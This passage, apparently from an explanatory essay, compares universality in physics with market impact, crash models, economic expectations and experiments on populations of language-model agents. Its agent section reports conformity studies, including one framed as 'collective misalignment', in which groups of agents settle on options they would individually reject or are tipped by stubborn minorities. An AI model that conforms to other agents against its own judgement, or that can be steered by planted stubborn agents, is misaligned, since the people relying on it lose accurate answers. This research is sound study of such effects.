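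Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, randomly shuffled the trader codes in the Tokyo data, leaving the orders and prices unchanged. The resulting artificial metaorders, made up of different traders' orders, followed the same square-root law with the same coefficient. Maitrier and colleagues attribute this to anonymity, since other traders cannot see who sent an order and so respond to all orders in much the same way.

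At least part of the similarity between traders comes from the exchange's rule of hiding their names, and would arise even if their strategies did not average out at all. On an exchange that published names, an order from a fund known for good information might well move the price further. But anonymity does not explain why the exponent is one half.

### A hidden order book

The best-known minimal model for the exponent is the *latent order book*, which Bouchaud, Mastromatteo, Tóth and others developed from 2011 onwards. Many people who would sell at a slightly higher price have not yet told the exchange. In the model, the prices they have in mind drift at random, and when a potential buyer's price meets a potential seller's, the two trade and leave the book. As a result, few potential sellers remain close to the current price. Their density is zero at that price and rises with the distance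 x above it. Near a point where a smooth curve starts from zero, it is usually close to a straight line, so the density is about Γx, where Γ is a constant. To buy Q shares, a fund has to push the price up past enough sellers:

Q = Γx²/2, so x = √(2Q/Γ)

The model leaves out news, profits, market makers (firms that continually offer to both buy and sell) and people's reasons for trading. Their reasons for changing their minds affect only Γ, much as the collisions in the lattice gas affect only its viscosity.

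The full model also describes how the hidden orders recover over time, and so predicts that impact is proportional to Q for small orders and follows the square root only for larger ones. This change appears in the data, but Maitrier and colleagues note that it happens at volumes about 300 times smaller than predicted. The usual defence is that the hidden orders come from slow traders, who account for only about one three-hundredth of the volume. But in Tokyo, traders who took longer than a session to switch between buying and selling accounted for roughly half of the volume.

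Bouchaud and colleagues, who include three of the people who built the model, describe a related failure. When a fund's share of trading is small, impact in the model depends on trading speed. Buying at 1% of market volume should therefore move the price about 3.2 times as far as buying the same amount at 0.1%, but the data show no such difference.

Maitrier and colleagues try to save the hidden order book by applying it to each child order separately. Market makers pass the shares among themselves until someone who wants to keep the position takes them, which moves the price by an amount proportional to √q for an order of q shares. This impact then fades as one over the square root of time. After N equally spaced child orders, the total is proportional to

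√q (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N) ≈ 2√(qN) = 2√Q

so the square-root law for the metaorder follows from one for its parts. But if impact faded this quickly, prices should tend to reverse after trades, and real price changes are close to unpredictable. Their paper leaves this problem open.

Julius Bonart, who also worked on the latent order book, starts from that unpredictability instead. In *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026), he argues that prices would behave like a random walk with or without any one investor, so the investor's own effect must build up like one too. After n steps, a random walk is typically about √n steps from where it started.

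Bouchaud and colleagues object that this is a typical distance, whereas the impact law describes an average movement in the direction of the trade. A random walk goes up as often as down, so its average movement is zero. Bonart's argument would give the law only if market participants could recognise when a metaorder begins, which is very hard when orders are anonymous. Bouchaud and colleagues describe a model market with unpredictable prices in which the impact of an isolated metaorder grows faster than the square root. In this model, the persistence of buying and selling measured for Apple would give an exponent of 0.83. They add that, on one reading of Bonart's argument, a purchase long after an investor's previous one should not follow the law. The trading records of their own firm, Capital Fund Management, do not seem to support this prediction, but they say they need to look at this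 again.

Square-root impact still has no agreed explanation, as *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) acknowledged. Exponents close to one half in shares, futures and early Bitcoin trading make it unlikely that the rules of one exchange are responsible. But researchers have not agreed on a coarse-graining transformation that explains these exponents. The theory of fluids was in a similar position in 1945, when Guggenheim's data fell on one curve but the renormalization group was still decades away.

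### Crashes as critical points

In 2000 Anders Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and Didier Sornette proposed a more direct analogy with magnets. Their model starts from the assumption that investors want compensation for the risk of a crash. If a crash would reduce the price by a fraction k, and the chance of one is h per day, the price has to rise by about kh per day for as long as no crash happens. A 1% daily chance of a 20% fall requires a rise of 0.2% a day. Adding up these rises gives

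log[p(t)/p(t₀)] = k ∫h dt

where the integral runs from t₀ to t.

Traders in the model imitate their neighbours in a network, and a crash happens when a large group of them suddenly want to sell. A magnet's susceptibility grows as a power law near its critical temperature, so the model assumes that h grows in the same way as a critical time t_c approaches. Prices before some crashes also seem to oscillate faster and faster, which the model includes through a cosine:

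h ≈ (t_c − t)^(−a) [B₀ + B₁ cos(ω log(t_c − t) + ψ)]

The exponent a is between 0 and 1. Because the cosine contains a logarithm, the time left until t_c shrinks by the same factor from one peak to the next. For example, the peaks might come 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 weeks before t_c. Physicists find such patterns in hierarchical networks, which look the same only when magnified by particular factors.

Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall (2017) point out in *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* that the formula for h is an assumption that nobody derived from a model of how traders behave. They also argue that crashes do not form a universality class in the strict sense, because they don't share an exponent. The exponents for the crashes of 1987 and 1997 are within 5% of each other, but the 1929 exponent differs substantially. Hans-Christian Graf von Bothmer and Christian Meister examined 88 years of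 Dow Jones index data and found no value around which the exponents cluster.

Jhun and colleagues nevertheless think the model provides a minimal model explanation. On their account, the shared pattern is the accelerating oscillation. Renormalization takes many different networks of imitating traders to more than one fixed point, but all of these fixed points produce such oscillations, so the details of who imitates whom don't matter. Rice agrees.

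They add that the same model can also explain crashes causally. By Woodward's test, long-range imitation causes crashes if breaking up the network would prevent them. This explains why markets crash at all, whereas the minimal model explanation shows why crashes resemble one another.

This reading depends on the pattern being real, which Jhun and colleagues assume for the sake of argument. One reason for doubt is that the price formula has seven adjustable numbers, which makes it easy to fit. Its builders also inferred the roughly hierarchical network largely from the oscillations, so the oscillations are little independent evidence for it. The class is also much looser than the Ising class, where membership fixes β to three decimal places.

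A good forecasting record would help, but Jhun and colleagues claim only that the model is "possibly" predictive. They cite several comparisons with past data and one set of real-time forecasts, and Sornette was an author of most of these studies. Fitting the formula to known crashes does not show how often the same pattern appears without a crash following. The model also allows for false alarms, because a is less than 1 and the total risk up to t_c is therefore finite. If h adds up to 1 over that period, the market has a 37% chance of reaching t_c without a crash, so a single failed forecast proves little. A fair test needs many forecasts with dates fixed in advance, counts the failures, and compares the results with how often crashes happen anyway.

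The rules of the exchange may matter for crashes too. In 2016 the New York Stock Exchange's rules required trading to stop for 15 minutes after a market fall of 7% or 13%, and for the rest of the day after a fall of 20%. Jhun and colleagues argue that such a halt slows trading without changing who imitates whom. It may make matters worse, because every trader learns at the same moment that the market is in trouble.

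## Tests on populations of language-model agents

In these experiments, an agent is a program that sends a language model a prompt describing the agent's situation and acts on the reply. Researchers can't rerun a real trading day with different traders, but they can rerun a market or debate built from such agents as often as their budget allows, changing the model, the wording or the network each time. Several groups have tested whether populations of these agents behave like an Ising magnet.

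### One curve for ten models

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) gave groups of agents an arbitrary choice between two options, k and z. At each step, one agent was picked at random, shown a list of all the others with the option each supported, and asked which option to support. The agents had no memory, and the prompt gave them no reason to agree. In groups of 50, agents built on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, while agents built on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

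To explain the difference, the three researchers measured how an agent's choice depends on m, the lead of one option over the other as a fraction of the group. For nine of ten models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(Km)]

K, called the majority force, acts as the coupling. At K = 0, the agent chooses between the two options with equal probability. At K = 2, it sides with a 60–40 majority 69% of the time. The tenth model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, tended to go against small majorities.

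Because every agent sees all the others, the lead m settles where m = tanh(Km), and the threshold for taking a side is again K = 1. At K = 1.5, a group of 50 splits about 46 to 4. Unanimity requires stronger coupling. Once everyone agrees, an agent that is asked again switches sides with a probability of about e^(−2K), so a group of N contains about Ne^(−2K) dissenters on average. This average is below one only if K exceeds ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

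### A coupling that changes with the size of the group

For most of the models, K fell as the group grew. It dropped below the level needed for unanimity at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, K was still well above that level at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

Universality is harder to test if adding agents also weakens the coupling between them. Runs of different sizes give a critical exponent only if the components stay the same while their number changes, but in this case a population of 400 would differ from one of 100 in both size and coupling strength.

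Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, looked for the cause. Agents followed a clear majority of 75–25 at any list length, but their response to slight majorities weakened as the list grew. Adding the two totals to GPT-4o's prompt removed this weakening. Itkin concludes that the critical group size reflects how well an agent reads a long list. However, GPT-4o could say which option was more common at any length when the prompt asked only for that, and De Marzo and colleagues also found no major difference in simple counting tasks. It seems the model can count but doesn't reliably do so when asked for a preference. Either way, researchers can avoid the problem by supplying the totals.

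Newer models may not have this problem. In Itkin's tests, K stayed at about 1.9 for a DeepSeek model regardless of group size. This is enough to maintain a 97% majority in a population of any size, although unanimity becomes unlikely above about 45 agents. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even slight majorities so consistently that K was too large to measure.

### What a shared curve shows

If one plots P against Km instead of m, the data from the nine models fall on a single line, which De Marzo and colleagues call universal behaviour. This plot compares individual agents, whereas Guggenheim's similar-looking plot of eight fluids compared whole fluids. The single line shows that the components are alike apart from one number, but a universality class is surprising because its members' components differ.

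Nor does the collective behaviour near the threshold depend on this particular curve. Suppose that an agent's average response to a small lead m is Km − cm³, where c is any positive number. The group then settles at

m² = (K − 1)/c

The exponent β is therefore 1/2 for any such curve, as it is for tanh. But if c is negative, the group can jump from an even split to a large majority. If K is negative, as it seems to be for GPT-3.5 Turbo, groups stay near an even split.

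The experiment supports the claim that one formula fits many models once its parameters are adjusted, which is a separate finding from a shared universality class. A shared class follows almost automatically when every agent sees every other, because averaging over the whole group removes everything except the signs of K and c. It would also reveal little specific to language models, since van der Waals's theory of fluids has the same exponent. A direct test of the class would move K through 1 in small steps, perhaps by varying how clearly the prompt shows the majority, and measure how m grows.

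### Biased opinions and determined minorities

The labels k and z were chosen with care. With "yes" and "no", the models strongly preferred "yes". De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, turned to options that do mean something. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from cats or dogs to gun rights or gun control. The curve now needs a second number:

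P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[K(m + b)]}

Here b is the agent's bias, measured as the lead the other option needs to make the agent undecided. The formula fitted almost all combinations of model and opinion pair.

When K is above 1, a biased group can have two stable states. In one, most agents support the option they favour. In the other, they support the option they would reject if nobody else had an opinion, and each is held there by the rest. The second state exists only if b is smaller than

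b_c = √(1 − 1/K) − (1/K) artanh √(1 − 1/K)

For K = 2 this is 0.27, so agents that prefer tea can get stuck on coffee if they become undecided when coffee leads 60–40 (b = 0.2), but not if they hold out until it leads 65–35 (b = 0.3).

To check this, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 opinion pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly distinguished the pairs where groups stayed on that side from those where they returned to the favoured side. More than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B were in the range with two stable states, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

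Two numbers measured from single replies are enough to tell which regime a group is in, without following individual agents. Engineers similarly use a column's stiffness and dimensions to tell whether it will buckle.

The same formula predicts how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a majority. In one experiment with 50 ordinary Gemma agents, 35 stubborn agents moved the group from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification", and the group kept that position after the stubborn agents left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect.

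If there are z stubborn agents for each ordinary one, the lead that ordinary agents see is (m + z)/(1 + z), where m is the lead among ordinary agents, counted in the stubborn agents' direction. The old majority survives until this shift removes its stable state. For agents without any bias, solving the equation gives:

| Coupling K | Stubborn agents needed per 100 ordinary agents |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 |
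| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 32 |

Stronger conformity makes the existing majority harder to overturn. A bias towards the stubborn agents' option reduces the number of stubborn agents needed to overturn it, and in some experiments fewer than 10 per 100 were enough. The measured tipping points clustered around the predictions for all nine models.

In a related test, the *naming game*, agents meet in pairs and each tries to propose the same name for a thing as its partner, until the population shares a convention. A committed minority then keeps proposing a different name. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports how large that minority must be to replace the convention. For every language model and pair of conventions tested, this critical size approached the prediction of a mean-field model, in which agents respond to the population average, as the population grew. One set of runs with Qwen agents used populations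 of 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

Chance matters less in large populations, so averaging should remove this detail. The limiting size still depends on the agents. To know whether 10% or 30% is enough, one has to measure each model's responses, just as a physicist has to measure each magnet's critical temperature.

### Coupling and field on a square grid

Dimension makes no difference when every agent sees the whole population. To test for the two-dimensional Ising class, De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed identical agents on a square grid, where each sees only its four nearest neighbours. Each agent's state is "yes" or "no". The prompt lists the neighbours' states and asks the agent which state it would like to have. The control parameter is the sampling temperature, which sets how random a language model's replies are. De Nobili ran three small models,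 Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral 7B, on grids up to 35 agents wide, which took about a billion replies.

The method for measuring coupling and field needs only a record of the updates. For each one, De Nobili notes k, the number of "yes" neighbours minus the number of "no" neighbours, and the agent's reply. An Ising spin would obey

ln[P(yes)/P(no)] = 2(h + Kk)

Plotting the left-hand side against k gives a line with slope 2K and intercept 2h. Agents that follow their neighbours produce a steep line, and agents with a fixed preference produce a high, flat one.

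In all three models, the field was much larger than the coupling. Llama had the strongest coupling, with K of about 0.35 at the lowest temperature, not far below the critical 0.44, but its field was about 2.8. Even with four "no" neighbours, the log-odds of "yes" are 2(2.8 − 1.4) = 2.8, so the agent replies "yes" 94% of the time. With four "yes" neighbours, it does so 99.98% of the time. The agents would therefore agree almost unanimously, but their influence on one another would contribute almost nothing to that agreement. Phi's coupling was close to zero at every temperature.

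An Ising magnet in a field changes gradually, without a phase transition. Raising the sampling temperature doesn't restore the transition, because it weakens the coupling along with the field.

The design probably exaggerated the field. "Yes" and "no" are the labels that De Marzo and colleagues had found too biased to use, and the prompt doesn't present matching one's neighbours as desirable. De Nobili swapped the two labels in half of the runs, which cancels the bias in some averages over all runs but not within each run. In preliminary tests, other prompts greatly changed the balance between coupling and field. The result therefore describes three small models with one prompt, and larger models with neutral labels might behave quite differently.

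### A matching exponent

De Nobili also measured how the peak susceptibility grows with grid width L. In the two-dimensional Ising class, it grows as L^(7/4).

| Model | Measured γ/ν | De Nobili's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 ± 0.05 | Weak cooperation between agents |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.75 ± 0.13 | Coincidence |
| Mistral 7B | 2.01 ± 0.04 | Field dominates throughout |

The three models have different exponents, which is evidence against a shared universality class. Phi's exponent exactly matches the Ising value of 7/4, but Phi has almost no coupling, and agents that ignore their neighbours can't develop the long-range correlations that produce this value in a magnet. De Nobili attributes the match to how abruptly Phi's field disappears as the temperature rises.

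The match would be weak evidence even without the measurement of the coupling. Phi's grids were only 10 to 24 agents wide, and its value of 1.75 is just two standard errors below Mistral's 2.01. Other two-dimensional universality classes are also too close to rule out. In percolation, where components are open or blocked at random and a path may or may not cross the sheet, γ/ν is 43/24, or about 1.79. In the Potts model, which generalises the Ising model to more than two options, it is about 1.73 for three options. For four options it is exactly 7/4, the same as in the Ising model, so even a perfect measurement of γ/ν could not distinguish those two classes.

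Agents that ignore one another should give an exponent of 0, so it is puzzling that De Nobili attributes Mistral's exponent of 2 to ordinary independent fluctuations. The susceptibility is N/T times the variance of |m|, where T is the sampling temperature. For independent agents that variance falls as 1/N, so the factors of N cancel and the peak would not grow with N.

Differences between runs are a likelier explanation. The calculation pools runs with normal and swapped labels. If the typical |m| varies from run to run with variance v, independent agents have a susceptibility of about

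χ = [(1 − m²) + Nv]/T

The second term grows as L², so the measured exponent can be anything between 0 and 2, depending on which term is larger, even if no agent influences another. At Mistral's peak, |m| was close to 1 with one labelling and 0.5 with the other, so v is about 0.06. On a grid 35 wide at a temperature of 1.2, that gives a susceptibility of 64, most of the roughly 80 that De Nobili reports. For Phi, a standard deviation of about 0.13 between runs would give an exponent of 1.75 on a grid 16 wide. Calculating the variance within each run separately would show whether this happened.

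### Communities of agents with different personas

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) studied more varied populations. They ran about 10,000 communities, nearly all of 32 agents, and gave each agent its own persona. For political statements, the persona was a short profile of a person. For mathematics problems with two possible answers, it was the worked solution to some other problem. Friendly and unfriendly ties connected the agents. In each of eight rounds, every agent read its neighbours' latest messages, sorted into one inbox for friends and another for opponents, and answered the question again. Each community in the main experiment ran on one of four small models.

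Write +1 and −1 for the two answers, F for the sum of the answers of an agent's friends, and U for the sum of its opponents' answers. The best of their formulas for the agent's next answer amounts to

ln[P(+1)/P(−1)] = g + K_F F + K_U U

The field g depends on the persona and the question. One coupling measures the pull of friends, and the other, K_U, measures the pull of opponents. K_U is negative if agents move away from their opponents.

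Agents seldom change their answers, so a rule that copies the previous answer is usually right. El and colleagues therefore divided the agents' next answers into four groups, according to what the answer was and whether it had changed, and averaged each rule's success rates across the groups, a measure on which copying scores 50%. Their formula scored 75% to 86% on new questions when it predicted one round ahead, while a mean-field rule that used the whole community's average opinion scored 54% to 74%. The formula scored 61% to 77% when it predicted all eight rounds from the initial answers alone.

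The formula was fitted to communities with random networks, then tested on other networks. The percentages below for GPT-4o-mini show the score for the next round before the slash and the score for all eight rounds after it.

| Network | Political: mean-field | Political: fitted formula | Mathematics: mean-field | Mathematics: fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random networks | 59 / 57 | 86 / 77 | 65 / 56 | 85 / 66 |
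| Low-rank networks (ties follow a simple overall pattern) | 58 / 63 | 95 / 89 | 51 / 61 | 98 / 81 |
| Square grids | 65 / 62 | 93 / 84 | 71 / 60 | 95 / 71 |
| Triangular grids | 65 / 62 | 85 / 73 | 73 / 57 | 88 / 60 |

The formula is useful because it describes how an agent responds to its neighbours, and that response seems to stay much the same when the agent moves to another network. But El and colleagues fitted the formula's 19 parameters separately for each language model and type of question, and the results differ considerably. The pull of friends, in the formula's standardised units, ranged from about 1 for Gemma to 3 for GPT-4o-mini. On political questions, GPT-4o-mini moved away from its opponents, while Llama moved slightly towards them. This difference can change what the whole population does, because strong enough repulsion can keep two camps apart.

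On the mathematics problems, friends with the correct answer also had more influence than friends with the wrong one. This helps accuracy but breaks the up-down symmetry that the Ising class depends on.

Communities were not entirely predictable either. When El and colleagues ran each one four times with the same personas, question and network, the outcomes often differed. They therefore compared how often each type of outcome occurred with how often the formula predicted it. The predicted shares were off by about 3 percentage points on average for mathematics and 5 for politics.

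### When an average is enough

The mean-field rule did badly here because each agent saw only its own neighbours. Itkin argues more generally that whether one can replace agents with an average agent depends on what the agents see. If all N agents react to the same published figure, such as an inflation rate, the error from replacing them shrinks as 1/√N.

Private information can cause an error that doesn't shrink as more agents are added. Suppose half the agents read the inflation rate slightly too high and half read it too low by the same amount, so that the misreadings cancel. If those who read it too high spend £1 more and those who read it too low spend £3 less, average spending is £1 lower than if everyone had read the figure correctly. In general the gap is about ½f″σ², where f″ is the curvature of the agent's response and σ² is the variance of the misreadings.

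Itkin measured response curves for thirteen combinations of prompt and model, from five companies, and used them to simulate large populations. Twelve of the thirteen behaved as predicted. A signal that everyone shared averaged out, one shared only within separate communities left a lasting error, and tracking each community separately removed that error. With private signals, the outcome depended on the model. For some models the error kept falling up to about 100,000 agents, and for others it stopped falling at about 140. The curvature of a model's response is therefore an irrelevant detail when everyone reads the same figure and a relevant one when everyone reads it privately. (These populations consisted of fitted curves, so the result tests the mathematics more directly than it tests live agents.)

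### Two rates that predict which population reaches order

Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, tested four current models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each model ran all 81 agents on its own triangular grid. An agent takes one of three roles, sees the roles of its six neighbours, and has a conflict with every neighbour in the same role. The goal given in the prompt is for no agent to have a conflict. The prompt also tells the agent that it can set the weights of a die and choose whether to roll it.

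A population can get stuck. Suppose three of an agent's neighbours hold role A, two hold role B and one holds role C, and the agent also holds C. It has one conflict, and changing role would give it two or three. If every agent in such a position keeps its role, the remaining conflicts never disappear, so at least one agent has to accept more conflicts for a while.

Before running the grids, Wang used single queries to measure how often an agent changes role when it has no conflict, and how often it leaves a position like the one above after rolling the die. Agents without a conflict almost never changed role. Claude left the position in 21 of 96 queries, DeepSeek in 4 of 2,096, and GPT and Qwen in none. Wang then simulated a simple rule with these two rates and no language model. In the simulation, Claude's population had a 94% chance of eliminating all conflicts within 40 rounds, and the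 others had at most an 8% chance.

Claude's population did so in both runs, after 22 and 34 rounds. In the runs shown, the other three populations were stuck with 17, 17 and 22 conflicts at round 40. The rates on the grid were also similar to those for single agents. Claude's agents left such positions in 27% of updates on the grid and 22% of single queries.

The simple rule works here as a minimal model. It leaves out everything about the four language models except two rates, yet still separates the population that reaches order from those that don't. However, Wang tested only two starting arrangements, and only one model's population reached order. A cruder rule, that a population reaches order if its agents sometimes accept a worse position, would have given the same four predictions. Models with intermediate rates would be a harder test. Wang does not claim to have found a phase transition.

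Claude's agents also do not behave like spins at any single temperature. On average they gave weights of 0.74 to staying, 0.26 to one extra conflict and 0.003 to two. The first two weights imply a temperature of about 1, but at that temperature the third should be about 0.09, thirty times the observed value. The agents also stopped rolling once they had no conflict, so the population stayed in the ordered state, whereas a magnet above absolute zero keeps fluctuating. The universality classes of equilibrium magnets are therefore probably the wrong ones to look for.

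Which rate matters also depends on the task. In another experiment, twelve agents moved in opposite directions along three lanes and could pass each other only if they didn't choose the same cell. Claude agents sorted themselves into one-way lanes without a die, because their replies already varied. When a blocked Claude agent met the same situation again, it changed its answer about half the time, compared with one time in twenty for GPT. GPT agents formed one-way lanes only with the die, and only from one of the two starting arrangements.

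### Populations that mix models

In most of these experiments, every agent in a population used the same language model. Such experiments compare uniform populations with each other, as Guggenheim compared pure fluids, and do not show what happens when agents in the same population use different models.

El and colleagues ran one mixed community, with 32 agents on GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The fitted formula used the same pair of couplings for both halves and scored 82% on political questions and 80% on mathematics when predicting one round ahead. Over all eight rounds it scored 70% and 67%. The mean-field rule, which ignores who is connected to whom, did better on mathematics over eight rounds, at 71%. The test used one network, one pair of models in equal numbers, and a single run for each question, so it can't show how the outcome depends on the mixture.

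A stronger test would vary the proportions of the models in the population. When every agent sees every other and none is biased, order should appear once the average coupling passes 1. If some agents have a coupling of K = 0.7 and the rest have K = 1.9, the population should start to take sides when a quarter of the agents have the higher coupling. A researcher could measure both couplings from single replies, predict the threshold, and check it with populations of several sizes. If order appeared at a very different proportion, the difference between the models would not have averaged out.

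### Power laws on a forum for agents

Outside the laboratory, agents already interact on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. De Marzo and colleagues note that researchers have found patterns there that are typical of human social networks. On human forums, comments often follow a power law, in which a few posts attract an enormous number of comments and most attract hardly any. Such similarities suggest that people and language models might belong to one universality class, but do not establish it.

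Power laws can arise without a critical point. Suppose a discussion starts with one comment, the number of comments doubles every hour, and the discussion has an even chance of ending in any hour. The chance of lasting t hours is then 1/2^t, and a discussion that lasts that long has 2^t comments. So the chance of reaching at least x comments is 1/x, which is a power law. The same argument would work for rumours or bacteria. The exponent depends only on how fast discussions grow compared with how fast they end, so two forums could share it by accident. Itkin warns that an outside influence acting on everyone can also produce a power law without a phase transition.

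Human and AI forums could also share a pattern for more ordinary reasons. If both sites show popular posts first, those posts will attract more comments, whoever is reading. Language models learn from human writing, including forum posts, so each agent may reproduce human habits individually. One could test the first explanation by running the same agents on two copies of a forum, one that ranks posts by popularity and one that shows them in random order. If the power law appeared only in the first copy, the ranking rule would be its cause.

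## How strategic components make small differences matter

De Marzo and colleagues measured two numbers from single replies and used them to predict how whole groups of agents would behave. This worked because the agents kept responding in the same way once they were in a group. Every universality argument so far has relied on something staying fixed in a similar way. A magnet's own couplings, for example, don't change while a physicist coarse-grains the description of it.

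A strategic component's rule depends on what it expects, so a change in expectations can move the system to another point in its parameter space. Suppose that traders who all see one another normally follow the crowd with a coupling K of 0.9, which rises to 1.1 if they expect a rush. Most of such a population takes the same side once K passes 1, so a rumour of a rush is enough to carry it across the transition, even with no change in the trading rules and no news about the shares. A change in expectations puts universality at risk when it moves the system in a relevant direction. If it alters only irrelevant details, the market stays in the same universality class.

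Expectations cause difficulty only when components don't form them by a fixed procedure. Players in the minority game follow a fixed procedure based on their scores, but people also react to news, such as a government announcement or a paper about their own behaviour.

### Inflation that people expect

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticised how economists used statistical models to advise governments. The models' equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices had parameters estimated from past data. To compare policies, economists put each one into the equations and kept the parameters fixed. But the parameters summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. Lucas concluded that changing the policy would change the parameters too.

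One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency for employment and output to be high when inflation is high. In his model, sellers are spread over many separate markets. Each seller sees the price in her own market rise but can't tell whether buyers want more of her product or all prices are going up. Producing more is worthwhile only in the first case, so she judges from how common each has been in the past. Averaged over all markets, this gives

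output above trend = s × (inflation − expected inflation), where s = βτ²/(σ² + τ²)

Here β measures how strongly sellers respond when their own price rises relative to others, τ² is the variance of price movements that affect one market only, and σ² is the variance of unexpected movements in the general price level.

Suppose that β is 1 and the two variances are equal, so that s is 0.5, and that everyone expects inflation of 2%. Output is then 1% above trend in years with 4% inflation and 1% below it in years with none. An economist who plotted these years would see a stable line and could forecast well from it. But a government that raised inflation permanently to 4% would get no extra output once sellers expected 4%. If the new policy also made inflation more erratic, so that σ² rose to four times τ², s would fall to 0.2 and even surprise inflation would affect output less.

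Expectations can also make a policy stronger. Lucas considers a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. A firm that expects the credit to end soon has a reason to buy now, while a firm that expects it to last can wait. He calculates that a credit that is typically available for one year and then absent for five could have about 4.5 times the effect that the standard method predicts, because the standard method treats every credit as permanent. (The figure assumes that firms adjust fully within a year.)

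These calculations come from models and don't measure how much real parameters shift. Lucas did point to signs of shifting in how forecasters worked. They frequently re-estimated their wage and price equations and rarely used data from before 1947, although more data should have improved their estimates. He accepted that their short-term forecasts were good but argued that this was no evidence that the models could compare policies.

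As a remedy, he proposed estimating how the parameters depend on the policy, which is possible if the government follows a rule that people understand. In his price model, only unexpected inflation affects output, and this regularity holds under every policy.

The formula for the spread between bids and offers in London needs similar care. If the exchange introduced a fee for cancelling orders, traders would place and cancel orders at different rates, so putting the old rates into the formula would probably give the wrong spread, even if the formula still held.

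### Publishing a regularity

Unlike the struts that Euler's formula describes, traders can read published research about their market and act on it. Researchers have found many characteristics that predict which shares will do better than others, such as company size or a recent rise in the share price. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) measured what happened to 97 of these predictors after publication.

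For most of the predictors, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares that the original study favoured and betting against the fifth at the other extreme. Over the years the original studies covered, the return averaged 0.58% a month, or about 7% a year. It was 26% lower between the end of a study's data and its publication, a gap that averaged 56 months, and 58% lower after publication, or about 3% a year.

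Researchers who examine many characteristics will find some that predicted returns only by luck, and these should stop predicting returns as soon as the original data end. If luck explains all of the first fall, publication accounts for the remaining 32 percentage points. McLean and Pontiff regard this as a minimum, since some traders probably learned of the predictors before they were published.

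Several of their other findings suggest traders were learning from the research. Trading in the relevant shares increased after publication. Returns fell more for the predictors that had originally been most profitable, and less where the shares were risky or expensive to trade. The fall remained when they allowed for a general trend over time. Its size is less certain, because the two falls were only about 10% and 35% in their 2013 draft, which was based on 82 predictors.

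McLean and Pontiff also discuss the economist John Cochrane's argument that predictors should last if they reflect risk. If certain shares pay more because they are riskier, investors who read about the higher return still have the same reason to avoid them. Publication gives traders a reason to change what they do when the regularity depends on a mistake that they can profit from or stop making.

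### The same mistake under two kinds of response

Often a few components reason poorly and the others know it. Whether the poor reasoning matters then depends on how the others respond. Suppose each member of a large population chooses a number, such as a price, and X is the average choice. Sophisticated members predict X correctly and choose c + bX, where b and c are constants.

If b is positive, the choices are *strategic complements*, meaning a higher average gives each player a reason to choose a higher number. Shops' prices are often complements, since a shop whose rivals cut their prices usually has to cut its own. If b is negative, the choices are *strategic substitutes*. For example, when other farmers plant more wheat, the price falls and each farmer has a reason to plant less.

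If everyone is sophisticated, the average settles at X* = c/(1 − b). Now let a share q of the players be naive and miss this equilibrium by d, perhaps because they haven't noticed some change. They choose X* + d, so

X = (1 − q)(c + bX) + q(X* + d)

Since c equals (1 − b)X*, subtracting X* from both sides gives

X − X* = (1 − q)b(X − X*) + qd

and therefore

X − X* = qd/[1 − (1 − q)b]

If a fifth of the players are naive and b is 0.9, the average is 0.71d from the equilibrium. The sophisticated players know where the equilibrium would have been, but each does best by choosing 0.64d away from it, in the same direction as the naive players. If b is −0.9, they do best by choosing 0.10d away in the opposite direction, and the average is only 0.12d from the equilibrium.

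| Share of naive players | b = 0.9 | b = 0.5 | b = 0 | b = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.34d | 0.10d | 0.05d | 0.03d |
| 20% | 0.71d | 0.33d | 0.20d | 0.12d |
| 50% | 0.91d | 0.67d | 0.50d | 0.34d |

As b approaches 1, the average misses by nearly d, however few naive players there are. A magnet in which every spin responds to the average spin behaves the same way just above its critical temperature. A small field h produces a magnetization of h/(1 − K), where K is the coupling. The response b corresponds to K, and the naive players' error corresponds to h.

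The number of players doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger population doesn't reduce the effect of the error. This holds only if the naive players share the same error. If 200 naive players among 1,000 made independent errors of typical size d, the average would be off by only about 0.05d, even with b at 0.9.

Economists have studied such mixtures since Haltiwanger and Waldman's *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985). Their *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989) examines which group has a disproportionate influence when choices are complements. In the simple version above, the naive group does, because the average misses by more than qd whenever b is positive.

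### An experiment with prices

Fehr and Tyran (2007), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, tested the idea on students in Zurich. The students, in groups of four, each chose a price between 1 and 30 in each of 30 periods. Earnings depended on the student's own price and the average price of the other three. In one version of the game, the best price rose one for one with that average, and in the other it fell one for one, except close to the equilibrium, where it was constant in both. The two versions had the same equilibrium, and a given mistake about the others' average price reduced earnings by the same amount in each.

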